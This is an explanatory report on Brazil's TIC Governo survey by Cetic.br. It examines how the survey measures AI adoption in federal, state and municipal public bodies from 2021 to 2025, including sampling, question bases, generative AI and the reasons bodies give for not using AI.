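# Cetic.br's TIC Governo Eletrônico survey and AI in Brazil's public sector

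## How the survey works and what it measured before AI

TIC Governo is a survey of how Brazilian public bodies use information and communication technologies (TIC in Portuguese). Cetic.br, a research centre in São Paulo, has run it every two years since 2013. It covers federal and state bodies and, separately, the *prefeituras*, the executive governments of the municipalities. The survey was called TIC Governo Eletrônico (ICT Electronic Government) until the seventh (2025) edition, whose fieldwork began in July 2025 (Cetic.br, *New edition of the ICT Government begins data collection*, 2025). Cetic.br added questions on AI for federal and state bodies in 2021 and for municipal governments in the 2025 edition, published in July 2026.

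CGI.br, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, commissions the survey. The committee dates from 1995 and has members from government, business, civil society and the scientific community. In 2005 it delegated part of its work to NIC.br, a private non-profit organisation that registers domain names ending in .br. According to NIC.br's *Relatório Anual 2025*, Cetic.br is the department that produces its statistics on the Internet in Brazil. Cetic.br is also a regional centre under the auspices of UNESCO.

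The federal government supports the survey but does not run it. Cetic.br's *ICT in Government*, a page of questions and answers for respondents, lists the institutional support of the federal Digital Government Secretariat and a group of specialists from universities, government and civil society who validate the method. Some of these advisers come from bodies that the survey covers. The acknowledgements in CGI.br's *TIC Governo Eletrônico 2013* (2014), for example, include staff of the Federal Court of Accounts. The secretariat's ministry also sends federal executive bodies a WhatsApp message or a circular letter about the survey, and interviewers can refer to it when an official hesitates.

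### Websites first

Cetic.br began asking households and companies about their use of online government services in 2005. In 2010 it ran a survey, also called TIC Governo Eletrônico, on what citizens and companies wanted from these services. Because of the results, the centre decided to study how public bodies supplied these services, and in 2013 it surveyed those bodies for the first time, using indicators that allow comparison between countries (Cetic.br, *Debate among specialists marks the launch of the publication TIC E-Government 2013*, 2015). The definitions come from the Partnership on Measuring ICT for Development, a consortium that includes the International Telecommunication Union and Eurostat.

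The survey's purpose was to find out what equipment and connections public bodies had, how they managed them, which services and information they put online, and whether citizens could take part in decisions over the Internet. In the first edition, Cetic.br (2014) reported that 94% of federal and state bodies had a website and 90% offered at least one service on it. Among municipal governments, 84% had a website and 66% reported at least one service.

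As a share of municipal governments with Internet access, the municipal website figure rose from 84% in 2013 to 88% in 2015 and 93% in 2017, according to Cetic.br's *TIC Governo Eletrônico 2017*. By 2025 it had reached 96%. The rise from 2013 to 2015 could be sampling error, because Cetic.br interviewed only 334 municipal governments in 2013, and a simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of about four points at 84%, as large as the rise itself. The rise over the full period is well beyond that margin.

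The share of municipal governments with an information technology (IT) department changed far less. Outside the state capitals, it was 45% in 2013, 42% in 2019 and 49% in 2025, according to Cetic.br's *TIC Governo 2025* (2026), the presentation of the latest results. Nearly every town got a website, but about half still had no IT department. The share of municipal governments that take requests for street cleaning, pothole repairs or lighting through WhatsApp or Telegram rose from 28% in 2019 to 64% in 2025.

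Some series are shorter because Cetic.br revises the questionnaire each time. In 2023, for instance, it dropped the questions on computers and information security practices, along with a set on the COVID-19 pandemic that it had used only in 2021.

### Census and sample

The survey has two units of analysis, one for federal and state bodies and one for municipal governments, each with its own questionnaire and results. Alexandre Barbosa, the manager of Cetic.br, warned at the first release that large differences between the two limit direct comparison. For most bodies, Cetic.br attempts a census, in which interviewers try to reach every one on the list. The 2025 edition divides the bodies as follows.

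| Level | Bodies | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | Executive, legislature, judiciary and Public Prosecutor's Office | Census |
| State | Legislature, judiciary and Public Prosecutor's Office | Census |
| State executive | Departments of education, health and finance; public defenders' offices | Census |
| State executive | All other departments and linked agencies | Sample |
| Municipal | 5,570 municipal governments, without Brasília | Census |

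Cetic.br samples state bodies because it lacks the money to interview all of them, according to *Relatório Metodológico TIC Governo Eletrônico*, its methodology report for the 2023 edition. Its statisticians sort the remaining state executive bodies into six groups, by region and by whether the body is a department or a legally separate agency, and draw about 400 at random, in proportion to the size of each group. Brazil has no complete register of public bodies, so Cetic.br compiles the list from a federal database, official websites and a municipal survey by the national statistics office.

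Each body counts once, so a large ministry weighs as much in the federal percentage as a small regulator. A municipal government, including all its departments, counts as one body. Most municipalities are small. On the 2023 list, 2,451 of 5,569 had at most 10,000 inhabitants and only 48 had more than 500,000. A national percentage of municipal governments therefore mainly describes small towns and is not a share of the population.

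Ipsos-Ipec, a private research company, collected the data for the 2025 edition between July 2025 and April 2026. It completed interviews with 576 federal and state bodies, a response rate of 74%, and with 3,253 municipal governments, a rate of 58%. Both rates were lower than in the 2023 edition, when they were 88% and 77%, according to Cetic.br's *Relatório de Coleta de Dados TIC Governo Eletrônico 2023*. In that edition, the municipal rate ranged from 97% in the South to 51% in the Northeast.

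Cetic.br weights the answers to compensate for bodies that did not respond. If 100 bodies belong to a census group and 80 answer, each of the 80 counts as 1.25 bodies. In sampled groups, each body's weight also accounts for bodies that were not selected. For municipal governments, statisticians first adjust the weights within cells defined by region, seven population classes and whether the town is a state capital. They then adjust the weights repeatedly until the totals by state, by capital status and by four population classes all match the real ones, a technique known as raking. At a 58% response rate, an average municipal answer represents about 1.7 municipal governments.

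Every estimate in the full tables has a margin of error at the 95% level, equal to 1.96 times the standard error. For the sampled state bodies, the margin reflects chance variation in which bodies were selected. The municipal survey is a census, so its margin reflects only non-response, on the assumption that within each cell the towns that answered resemble those that did not.

Nobody can test that assumption from the answers alone. Refusals account for few of the gaps. In 2023 interviewers recorded 41 municipal refusals, while 818 municipal governments were still awaiting another call when fieldwork ended. But town halls where interviewers can't find anyone to talk about computers may well use fewer of them, and if so, the published figures on technology are somewhat too high. The response rate was nineteen points lower in 2025, so this possible bias matters more than it did before.

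### One interview from start to finish

Finding a working phone number can be the hardest part of the survey. In 2023 a team searched official websites and social networks for missing numbers, and also asked at shops near the town hall.

On the phone, the interviewer follows the script in the municipal questionnaire of Cetic.br's *TIC Governo 2025*. She confirms the name of the municipality and asks for the IT department or, if there is none, for whoever is responsible for computers, networks or the Internet. She explains that participation is voluntary and the answers are confidential, and asks for express permission to record the call and use the data.

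The interviewer then asks whether the official is the person in the municipal government most familiar with these technologies. If not, the interviewer asks for a colleague who knows them better, and ends the interview if the official cannot name one. The next question is how the official is employed. Permanent and temporary public employees qualify, as do political appointees and people on loan from a public IT company. Someone who works for a private contractor does not qualify, and the interviewer asks for a colleague on the public side.

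This last rule has an awkward effect in small places. Cetic.br found that 65% of municipal governments without an IT department used outsourced IT professionals in 2025. In those towns the person who knows the systems best is often barred from answering, and an administrator may answer instead. (The same rule runs through the definition of an IT department, which does not count if it consists only of outsourced workers.)

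An official who qualifies can continue by telephone or receive a link to an online form. The interviewer reads out what counts as part of the municipal government, then asks questions for about 35 minutes. In most municipalities, one person answers all the questions. In state capitals and municipalities with more than 500,000 inhabitants, the interviewer asks at the end of the technical part who manages digital content (the website, social networks and online contact with citizens) and interviews that person separately. Federal and state bodies follow the same two-part procedure, which takes about 45 minutes, but one interview is enough if the head of IT also manages digital content. The AI questions are in the technical part, so the IT official answers them.

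The result is one official's account, or at most two. The interviewer does not ask to see a contract, a system or a policy document. Some answers are checked for consistency, so if an official reports using the Internet but denies every type of connection, the interviewer repeats the question. Beyond that, Cetic.br depends on what the official knows and is willing to report. Confidentiality gives officials less reason to exaggerate, since no table will name the town, but it also prevents outsiders from checking an answer against public records. Relying on officials does little harm for a fact such as whether a website exists, but it does more for technology that a department bought on its own or that employees use without telling IT.

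### What respondents leave out

Cetic.br's *TIC Governo 2025* has one questionnaire for municipalities and another for federal and state bodies. Before the main questions, the interviewer tells municipal officials to include offices at other addresses in their answers but to leave out schools, hospitals, health centres, museums, libraries and the municipality's linked agencies, such as foundations and public companies. Officials in federal and state bodies hear a similar instruction, which also excludes police stations. Ministries and state departments leave out their linked agencies too.

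Many of those agencies are still counted at the federal and state levels, because Cetic.br surveys public foundations and *autarquias* (agencies with their own legal identity, such as regulators) separately. It does not do this for municipal ones. In its account of method for 2023, Cetic.br has each municipal government answer for its agencies and foundations too, but in the 2025 script it tells the official to ignore them. An official who follows the script leaves a municipal water or transport agency out of the count entirely.

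Cetic.br excludes some organisations from the survey at every level of government. It leaves out state-owned companies, universities and the post office, and in the municipalities it leaves out city councils.

These exclusions mean the survey could miss AI that is in daily use, such as software that helps read X-rays in a municipal hospital, a tutoring program adopted by one school, face recognition at a police station or a chatbot run by a city's transport company. Whether a system is counted can depend on who operates it. If the state health department buys the X-ray software and runs it centrally, the department's IT manager could reasonably report it; if the hospital buys it, the survey's instructions are to leave it out. The figures therefore describe AI in government administrative offices better than AI in places where citizens use public services in person.

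### Bases and filter questions

A percentage from the survey means little without its base, the group of public bodies it is calculated from. The base varies between questions because the survey uses filter questions, and a body's answers to these determine which later questions it is asked.

Suppose 50 of 100 towns have an IT department, and the interviewer asks only those 50 whether their IT staff have taken a course in data security. If 20 say yes, the share is 40% of towns with an IT department and 20% of all towns. It would be wrong to write that 40% of towns have trained their staff. It would also be wrong to conclude from the 20% that the other 80 towns have not, because 30 said no and 50 were not asked.

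Cetic.br usually prints the base, the group from which a percentage is calculated, above the chart or beneath the table. *Proporção de prefeituras que utilizaram intranet nos últimos 12 meses*, a table from 2013, shows that 39% of municipal governments had an intranet, and a footnote gives the base as 5,539 municipal governments with Internet access. That number is a weighted national estimate based on 334 interviews. Press releases can be less clear about the base. The 66% of municipal governments reported to have an online service in 2013 might be a share of all municipal governments or only of the 84% with a website. In the second case, the national figure would be about 55%.

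A percentage can mislead, even when its base is clearly stated, if that base includes governments that were not asked the question. Cetic.br reports that 33% of all municipal governments paid for cloud e-mail in 2025, but interviewers asked only those with an IT department, about half of the total. Among those, the share would be roughly two in three. The 33% figure includes the rest as if they had said no. Interviewers asked every federal and state body the same question, and 64% said yes. Part of the gap between municipal governments and these bodies therefore comes from municipal governments that interviewers did not ask.

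## The first counts of AI, 2021 and 2023

The share of federal and state bodies using AI rose from 24% in the 2021 edition to 30% in the 2023 edition. These are the first two figures in the series, and the 2025 edition has since superseded them. Researchers have used the 2021 answers to study which bodies adopted AI early.

### Why the count left out municipal governments

During the pandemic, Cetic.br began to measure AI, robotics and the Internet of Things (devices such as sensors and cameras that exchange data). In its book of results for 2021, Cetic.br said it asked public bodies about new technologies because they had the potential to improve public-sector work. The federal government had published a national AI strategy the same year. According to Cetic.br's *Relatório de Coleta de Dados TIC Governo Eletrônico 2021*, the centre added questions on AI, blockchain and the Internet of Things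 for federal and state bodies, and dropped a set of questions on software.

According to the press slides in Cetic.br's *TIC Governo Eletrônico 2021* (2022), only federal and state bodies received the new technology module. Municipal governments instead received a module on the pandemic, with questions on remote teaching and vaccination. In June and July 2021, interviewers tested the AI questions on eight state bodies and the pandemic questions on eight municipal governments.

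Cetic.br explains only in general terms that federal and state bodies answer more questions than municipal governments so that some modules can go into more detail. There was probably a practical obstacle too, since the AI questions went only to bodies with an IT department, and in 2019 fewer than half of the municipal governments outside the state capitals had one.

The municipal questionnaire did cover one technology that can involve AI. In 2021, 8% of municipal governments with a website had a chatbot or virtual assistant on it, according to Cetic.br's *ICT Electronic Government Survey 2021* (2022).

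### The wording of the question

The questionnaires for Cetic.br's *TIC Governo Eletrônico 2021* and *TIC Governo Eletrônico 2023* contain the same AI question, word for word. In translation, the interviewer asks whether, in the last 12 months, the public body used artificial intelligence technologies such as chatbots or virtual assistants, facial or image recognition systems, or tools for prediction and data analysis based on machine learning.

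The interviewer gives examples but no definition, a broad approach Cetic.br chose because experts do not agree on what counts as AI. An official could therefore say yes because of a chatbot that only follows a fixed menu. The question does not mention generative AI, although ChatGPT had been public for about eight months when the 2023 fieldwork began. IT managers might have disagreed on whether to say yes if employees were drafting letters with it.

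The survey gave respondents who answered yes a list of seven types of AI, which Cetic.br adapted from indicators that Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, recommends for companies. Respondents who answered no got a list of possible reasons for that answer. Neither list changed between the 2021 and 2023 editions. The only new AI questions in 2023 were about training for IT staff.

### What the 2021 edition found

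Interviewers reached 580 federal and state bodies between August 2021 and April 2022. AI had been used in the previous 12 months by 45% of federal bodies and 22% of state bodies. By branch, the shares were 55% in the judiciary, 50% in the Public Prosecutor's Office, 48% in the legislature and 20% in the executive, according to the 2021 table in Cetic.br's *Órgãos públicos federais e estaduais, por uso de tecnologias de inteligência artificial*.

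Cetic.br estimated, using weighted data, that about 70 federal and 304 state bodies used AI. Of these 374 bodies, 279 belonged to the executive, which had the lowest rate of AI use but by far the most bodies. The 50% for the Public Prosecutor's Office represents only about 15 bodies.

A separate 2021 study by the Federal Court of Accounts, which Cetic.br cites, also found that the judiciary used AI the most, mainly to automate routines such as distributing and analysing cases. Courts could share AI models through Sinapses, a national platform. The Federal Court of Accounts had its own tools, including Alice, which searches public tenders for irregularities. Cetic.br classes audit courts under the legislature, so some of the AI in that branch is used to check government spending rather than to make laws.

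The types of AI in use were as follows, as a percentage of all bodies at each level.

| Type of AI, 2021 | Federal | State |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning for prediction and data analysis | 32% | 9% |
| Workflow automation | 31% | 11% |
| Text mining and analysis of written language | 23% | 6% |
| Recognition and processing of images | 13% | 6% |
| Speech recognition | 10% | 4% |
| Generation of written or spoken language | 7% | 3% |
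| Physical movement of machines, such as robots and drones | 1% | 1% |

Only bodies that reported using AI answered this question, but the percentages are shares of all bodies. Among federal bodies with AI, about 70% used machine learning for prediction and analysis. Image recognition, including facial recognition, was much less common. The instruction to leave out police stations may have lowered its share.

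### A study of IT capacity and adoption

*Artificial intelligence in Brazilian public organizations*, an article published in April 2025 in the journal *Revista de Administração Pública*, compared public bodies that used AI with those that did not, which Cetic.br's public tables do not do. It used the 2021 microdata, the answers of individual bodies with their names removed. Two Cetic.br statisticians processed the data.

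The authors excluded bodies without an IT department, because interviewers had not asked them about AI, and bodies whose officials did not know or did not answer. This left a weighted estimate of 374 bodies with AI and 974 without, based on fewer than 580 interviews. (For the judiciary, the article gives 56 bodies with AI where Cetic.br's book has 53. The lower number is probably right, since it fits the published 55%.)

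The authors drew on Madan and Ashok's (2023) systematic review of research on AI in public administration to measure IT capacity. Their measure covered the technology a body uses internally and in its services, as well as its IT staff, structures and management processes. They compared the share of bodies with each feature in the two groups, taking each survey indicator separately rather than combining them into a score.

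| Feature, 2021 | Bodies with AI | Bodies without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-support systems | 77% | 48% |
| Geographic information systems | 60% | 44% |
| Big Data analysis | 52% | 21% |
| Cloud processing capacity | 43% | 21% |
| Licences, certificates or permits issued online | 65% | 39% |
| Chatbot or virtual assistant | 40% | about 10% |
| Data protection course for IT staff | 68% | 48% |
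| Appointed data protection officer | 52% | 34% |

Bodies with AI were also more likely to have an information security plan, a process for managing IT risks and a committee that governs IT. All bodies, with or without AI, had computers and the Internet, and nearly all had fibre connections and websites. The two groups did not differ significantly in whether they published public information, consulted citizens online or had someone in charge of applying the LGPD, Brazil's data protection law.

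The article concludes that only a small group of bodies had adopted AI and that adoption went together with IT capacity. Both conclusions fit the data, but the analysis is purely descriptive. The article calls some differences significant without naming a test in the text, and it uses no regression, which could have compared bodies of similar size, branch and level of government.

### Why the association does not settle the cause

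The paper states that it was not intended to establish a causal relationship. A single survey cannot show that having a committee and a cloud contract leads a state agency to adopt AI, because other differences between the bodies could explain both their capacity and their use of AI.

Part of the apparent effect of IT committees on AI use comes from the difference between federal and state government. Among federal bodies, 100% of those with AI had such a committee, but so did 98% of those without AI. Among state bodies, the shares were 48% and 34%. Combining the two levels gives about 58% of bodies with AI and 39% of those without. This 19-point gap is wider than the gap at either level because federal bodies made up 19% of the AI group but only 8% of the other. Size could affect the comparison in the same way, since 34% of bodies with at least 250 staff used AI in 2021, compared with 13%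 of smaller ones.

Causation could also run the other way. A court that starts an AI project may buy cloud processing for it, train its staff in data protection and set up a committee to oversee the work. Because the official reports all of this in one interview, the answers do not show which came first.

Some of the association comes from the questions themselves, because the survey's wording gives chatbots as an example of AI and the article also treats having one as a sign of capacity. More surprisingly, about 10% of the bodies that said they had no AI did have a chatbot. If all of these bodies, nearly 100 of them, had answered yes, the national figure for 2021 would have been around 30% instead of 24%. Officials may have decided that a chatbot with a simple menu was not AI, or the IT manager may not have thought of the chatbot and the official in charge of digital content reported it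 later.

Following the same bodies over time would better test whether capacity leads to AI adoption. If bodies with strong IT management but no AI in 2021 had adopted it by 2023 more often than similar bodies with weaker IT management, the evidence for a causal link would be stronger.

### What changed by 2023

Interviewers reached 677 federal and state bodies for the 2023 edition, between July 2023 and February 2024. The table shows the 2023 results, from that year's version of Cetic.br's *Órgãos públicos federais e estaduais, por uso de tecnologias de inteligência artificial*, beside those of 2021. Every figure is a percentage of all federal and state bodies in the group, including those interviewers did not ask about AI.

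| Group | Used AI, 2021 | Used AI, 2023 | "Not applicable", 2021 | "Not applicable", 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bodies | 24% | 30% | 13% | 9% |
| Federal | 45% | 49% | 3% | 1% |
| State | 22% | 28% | 15% | 10% |
| Executive | 20% | 26% | 15% | 10% |
| Legislature | 48% | 58% | 3% | 0% |
| Judiciary | 55% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Public Prosecutor's Office | 50% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| Up to 249 staff | 13% | 22% | 24% | 16% |
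| 250 staff or more | 34% | 38% | 3% | 3% |

The overall rise is probably real, since chance would not usually produce a six-point difference with this many interviews. Some of the smaller changes mean little because they represent so few bodies, about six for the four-point change at the federal level and about two for the six-point change in the Public Prosecutor's Office. The judiciary's gain of 13 points, roughly a dozen bodies, is more substantial. Small bodies gained more than large ones, although they started from a much lower level.

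Cetic.br asked about the seven types of AI again in 2023, but its summary, *ICT Electronic Government Survey 2023* (2024), covers only overall use and the reasons for not using AI. In 2021 the most common reason was a lack of trained people, which officials gave in 41% of federal and 38% of state bodies. In 2023 it was still the most common federal reason, at 34%, followed by AI not being a priority, at 25%. Among state bodies, the most common reason in 2023 was that AI was not a priority (35%), followed by lack of trained people and incompatibility with existing systems (32% each), then problems with data and lack of need or interest (31% each).

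The summary does not give the base of these percentages. Interviewers put the question only to bodies that had said they did not use AI, but the 2021 book gives the matching result for Big Data as a share of all federal bodies. If the AI reasons have the same base, the 41% in 2021 means that about four in five federal bodies without AI lacked trained people, because only half of federal bodies had said they did not use it. If the base is bodies without AI, the 41% means that about two in five of them lacked trained people.

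On either reading, the answers partly support the idea that low capacity holds back adoption. The Federal Court of Accounts also found in its 2021 study that public employees' limited knowledge of AI was the main barrier. But many state bodies said in 2023 that AI was not a priority or that they did not need it, and more training might not change their view.

### The 9% recorded as "not applicable"

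In 2023, 30% of federal and state bodies reported using AI, 60% said they did not and 1% did not know. Cetic.br recorded the other 9% as "not applicable" because they had no IT department, and the 2023 questionnaire limited its technology questions to bodies that had reported having one.

The 2021 figures confirm this reading. That year, Cetic.br found an IT department in 97% of federal and 85% of state bodies, and the remaining 3% and 15% match the "not applicable" shares in the AI table.

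Interviewers asked about AI only at federal and state bodies that had an IT department. Among those bodies, about 33% used AI in 2023, up from about 28% in 2021. The published figure rose slightly more because more bodies had an IT department in 2023 and so were asked the question. It would be wrong to report that 70% of federal and state bodies did not use AI in 2023, since that counts bodies that were never asked.

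Most of the bodies that interviewers skipped were probably not using AI, since they were mainly small state agencies, and small bodies reported less AI use. But some may have been using it through a contractor or a state-owned IT company. An agency that relies entirely on such a provider has no IT department under the survey's definition, so it would count as "not applicable" even if the provider ran a chatbot for it. Depending on how many such agencies there were, the true share using AI in 2023 could have been from 30% to 39%, before accounting for sampling error or mistaken answers.

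## AI use in the 2025 edition

In the 2025 edition, 59% of federal and state bodies had used AI in the previous 12 months, up from 30% in 2023. Cetic.br's *AI is present in six out of ten federal and state public* (2026), the press release on the results, also gives the first figure for municipal governments, 27%. Cetic.br changed which federal and state bodies it asked about AI between the two editions, but that explains at most 9 points of the 29-point increase.

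### The question and who heard it

The AI question has the same wording as in 2021 and 2023, with chatbots, facial or image recognition and machine-learning prediction as examples. Municipal officials answer the same question about the municipal government.

In 2023, interviewers skipped bodies without an IT department. Cetic.br removed that filter in 2025 and did not apply it to municipal governments either, although about half of them have no IT department. The 59% and the 27% are therefore shares of bodies that were all asked the question.

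The survey already had follow-up questions on types of AI and reasons for not using it. Cetic.br added one for users on what they use AI for and, in federal and state bodies, one on partnerships. The interviewer then asks all respondents, including those that don't use AI, about generative AI tools "such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or similar".

### How much of the rise is real

The table compares the official 2025 results with those of 2023. The middle column gives the highest possible share for 2023, assuming that every public body the interviewers skipped was using AI.

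| Group | 2023, published | 2023, highest possible | 2025 | Smallest possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bodies | 30% | 39% | 59% | 20 points |
| Federal | 49% | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| State | 28% | 38% | 58% | 20 points |
| Executive | 26% | 36% | 55% | 19 points |
| Legislature | 58% | 58% | 83% | 25 points |
| Judiciary | 68% | 69% | 94% | 25 points |
| Public Prosecutor's Office | 56% | 56% | 92% | 36 points |
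| Up to 249 staff | 22% | 38% | 54% | 16 points |
| 250 staff or more | 38% | 41% | 67% | 26 points |

The assumption is far too generous. Most of the skipped bodies were small, and about one in four small bodies with an IT department used AI in 2023. If the skipped bodies had used AI at that rate, the national figure would have been 32% rather than 30%. Interviewers skipped almost no bodies in the legislature or the Public Prosecutor's Office, and AI use still rose by 25 percentage points in the former and 36 in the latter, though the second figure is based on only about 11 bodies.

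Chance cannot account for the rest, since with this many interviews it would rarely shift the difference by more than about five points. Changes in the sample are a more serious concern. In 2025 Cetic.br listed public defenders' offices among the bodies it tries to interview in full, which the 2023 questionnaire did not do, but there are too few of them, about one per state, to move the total by much more than a point. The response rate also fell from 88% to 74%, and bodies without AI may have been less willing to take part in a survey about technology. But even if none of the bodies that didn't respond used AI, the 2025 figure would be roughly 44%, still above the highest figure for 2023.

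Officials could also answer the 2025 questionnaire online, which they could not do in 2023. Someone filling in a form can check with colleagues and may remember a system they would have forgotten on the phone. Officials may also understand the question differently now, although its wording has not changed. In 2021, about a tenth of the bodies that reported no AI had a chatbot. If their officials now consider chatbots AI, the survey would record a rise without any new technology. The published tables don't contain enough information to work out the size of either effect.

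The federal government does its own count, using a form that federal executive bodies must fill in every year. Santos, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) report in *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Executivo Federal* that 58 of the 234 bodies that answered in November 2025 had AI solutions in operation, up from 41 bodies in 2024, and that the number of solutions rose from 117 to 182. They work at the Digital Government Secretariat, which manages the form, and Cetic.br advised on its AI questions. The two counts are therefore not wholly independent, but this one also points to a real increase.

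Those 58 bodies are 25% of the total, while Cetic.br found AI in 70% of federal bodies. The two groups differ because the government's form has items for federal universities, which TIC Governo leaves out, while TIC Governo includes courts and the legislature. Most of the gap probably comes from what counts as AI, since a body can tell Cetic.br it used AI without having a finished system of its own.

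Another item in the form, where bodies place themselves on one of five levels of AI strategy, supports this reading. According to gov.br's *Autodiagnóstico SISP 2025*, 114 of the 234 bodies (49%) chose the lowest level, which means they had no structured AI initiatives and at most isolated efforts by technical teams. Another 85 were just starting to explore AI in a more organised way. Only 12 chose one of the top two levels, where AI systems are validated and running and the body works on their governance.

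### The first municipal count

Municipal governments in larger towns are much more likely to use AI. Cetic.br found AI use in 22% of municipalities with up to 10,000 inhabitants, 27% of those with more than 10,000 and up to 100,000, 54% of those with more than 100,000 and up to 500,000, and 85% of those with more than 500,000. Among state capitals, the figure was 81%.

Brazil has so many small towns that the national figure, 27%, is close to theirs. Multiplying each size group's percentage by its number of municipalities on Cetic.br's 2023 list gives about 1,480 municipal governments that use AI. Nearly 1,300 of these are in places with at most 100,000 people. Only about 40 are in cities of more than 500,000, even though large cities are much more likely to use AI.

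### Types of AI

According to Cetic.br's presentation of results, 39% of all federal and state bodies use AI to automate workflows, 35% to analyse text and 31% for prediction. Among bodies that use AI, the shares are about 66%, 59% and 53%. In its press release, Cetic.br mistakenly gives the lower figures as shares "among the public agencies using AI".

The next table keeps the published base, so each figure is a percentage of all bodies at that level.

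| Type of AI, 2025 | Federal | State | Municipal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow automation | 45% | 38% | 14% |
| Text mining and analysis of written language | 46% | 34% | 12% |
| Machine learning for prediction and data analysis | 39% | 30% | 7% |
| Generation of written or spoken language | 31% | 25% | 7% |
| Speech recognition | 26% | 20% | 5% |
| Recognition and processing of images | 12% | 22% | 9% |
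| Physical movement of machines, such as robots and drones | 2% | 3% | 3% |

On this base, municipal governments seem to be far behind in every type of AI except robots and drones. Much of that is because a smaller share of them use any AI. Among AI users, about half of municipal governments automate workflows, compared with roughly two-thirds of federal and state bodies. But image recognition is more common among municipal users (a third) than federal ones (about a sixth).

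Since 2021, AI use in federal bodies has grown mostly in language tasks. The share of these bodies generating text or speech with AI rose from 7% to 31%, text analysis from 23% to 46%, and speech recognition from 10% to 26%. Prediction rose only from 32% to 39%, and image recognition did not grow. State bodies started lower, and their AI use rose for almost every task, including prediction (9% to 30%) and image recognition (6% to 22%).

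### Purposes and partners

The percentages for each purpose of AI use are shares of all municipal governments, as Cetic.br's chart states, and the questionnaire offers a way to check this. An official who reports AI use cannot answer no to every purpose on the list. If he tries, the interviewer reads the list again. The published figures are 17% for improving public services, 17% for improving internal operations, 14% for supporting policies and core activities, 10% for monitoring public spending and 4% for other purposes. These add up to 62%, so if they were shares of AI users, more than a third of users would have no known purpose. Among municipal governments that use AI, about 63% use it to improve services and the same share use it to improve internal operations.

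Among federal bodies, 56% use AI to improve internal operations and 38% use it to improve services. Among state bodies, both figures are 43%. Using AI to monitor public spending is much more common in the legislature (59%) than in the executive (21%), which is unsurprising because Cetic.br counts audit courts as part of the legislature.

For partnerships to develop AI, the base really is the bodies that use it. Cetic.br's *Órgãos públicos federais e estaduais que possuem parcerias para o desenvolvimento*, the table for this question, gives these shares of federal and state users:

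- another public body, 54%
- a university or research centre, 29%
- a private organisation, 28%
- a non-profit foundation or association, 15%

The 54% equals about 32% of all federal and state bodies. Courts are especially likely to work with other public bodies (72%), which fits their practice of sharing models on a national platform. Larger bodies are more likely than small ones to work with universities (36% against 19%).

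A body that builds AI alone or buys a finished product may have no partnership to report. According to Santos and colleagues, 127 of the 234 bodies in the federal government's own count named in-house development as a way of obtaining AI solutions, making it the most common approach. Interviewers did not ask municipal governments about partnerships.

### Generative AI

The 2025 edition is the first with questions on generative AI for all bodies. An internal initiative is one to use these tools in a body's own processes, and a public one uses them to answer or serve citizens.

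| Level | Internal work | Services to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Federal bodies | 65% | 29% |
| State bodies | 56% | 28% |
| Municipal governments | 31% | 17% |

At every level, fewer bodies have AI initiatives for citizens than for internal use. The gap is widest in the Public Prosecutor's Office, where 88% of bodies have internal initiatives and 36% have public ones, and nearly as wide in the judiciary (86% and 35%). In cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants, it is only two percentage points (57% and 55%).

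Generative AI is an obvious possible reason for the rise from 30% to 59%. The 2023 survey had no question about it, so its contribution can't be calculated, but federal bodies' use of AI for language tasks has grown since 2021, as would be expected if officials had started using such tools to draft, summarise and transcribe. Generative AI is unlikely to explain all of the growth among state bodies, because their use of image recognition and prediction also grew. In telephone interviews, the interviewer mentions ChatGPT only after the official has answered the main AI question, so the new question about generative AI could not have prompted anyone to answer yes to the main one.

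Officials do not seem to place generative AI tools in the survey's older categories. Among all federal and state bodies, 57% have an internal generative AI initiative, but only 25% report using AI to generate language, which is what ChatGPT does. Among municipal governments, the figures are 31% and 7%.

### More generative AI than AI

More municipal governments report internal generative AI initiatives (31%) than report using any AI (27%). Since generative AI is a kind of AI, some officials must have answered inconsistently or some initiatives had not yet led to any use.

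At least 4% of municipal governments must have reported an internal generative AI initiative without reporting AI use. This minimum assumes that every government that reported using AI also reported such an initiative. If a third of them did not, the share would be 13%. Sampling error cannot explain the discrepancy, because the same officials answered both questions.

The figures by size, from the same presentation by Cetic.br, show where this happened.

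| Inhabitants | Any AI use | Internal generative AI initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 | 22% | 28% |
| More than 10,000 and up to 100,000 | 27% | 32% |
| More than 100,000 and up to 500,000 | 54% | 43% |
| More than 500,000 | 85% | 57% |

The generative figure exceeds the figure for all AI only in the two smaller groups. The differences of six and five points mean that at least about 290 municipal governments, about 5% of the total, are counted in the generative figure but not in the figure for all AI. Larger cities may have similar cases, but their percentages do not imply any.

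The wording of the questions could explain this. The first question gives chatbots, facial recognition and machine learning as examples, and the official in charge of computers in a small town may think of systems the town has bought and answer no if there are none. A later question names ChatGPT, which may remind the official that staff write letters with it. An official in a big city probably has some other AI system to report, and so answers yes to the first question.

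The questions also use different verbs. The first is about use in the last 12 months, while the second is about whether the town "has initiatives", which an official could take to include a project that has barely started. Cetic.br did not ask officials why they answered this way, so both explanations are guesses. One test would be to add ChatGPT to the examples for a random half of the municipal governments and see whether that half reports AI use more often. Until then, the 27% is best taken as a low estimate of municipal AI use in the everyday sense, since at least about 32% of municipal governments reported either AI use or an internal generative initiative.

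### Reasons for not using AI

Lack of trained people is the most common reason for not using AI at every level of government. Cetic.br's press release reports it for 19% of federal bodies, 21% of state bodies and 40% of municipal governments. These figures don't show that the shortage is twice as bad in the municipalities, because interviewers asked for reasons only where the official had said that the body did not use AI. The charts put 71% of federal bodies and 59% of state bodies under "not applicable".

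Comparing the levels of government requires dividing each published figure by the share of non-users, which Cetic.br puts at 29% of federal bodies and 41% of state bodies. For municipal governments, the share is about 73%, or slightly less if some officials did not know whether theirs used AI. The table gives each published figure beside the approximate share of non-users.

| Reason | Federal, all | Federal, non-users | State, all | State, non-users | Municipal, all | Municipal, non-users |
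|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of trained people | 19% | 66% | 21% | 51% | 40% | 55% |
| Privacy and data protection concerns | 15% | 52% | 16% | 39% | 27% | 37% |
| Costs seem too high | 12% | 41% | 18% | 44% | 34% | 47% |
| Data unavailable or of poor quality | 11% | 38% | 18% | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Incompatible with existing systems | 10% | 34% | 17% | 41% | 32% | 44% |
| Not a priority | 8% | 28% | 19% | 46% | 36% | 49% |
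| No need or interest | 6% | 21% | 14% | 34% | 35% | 48% |
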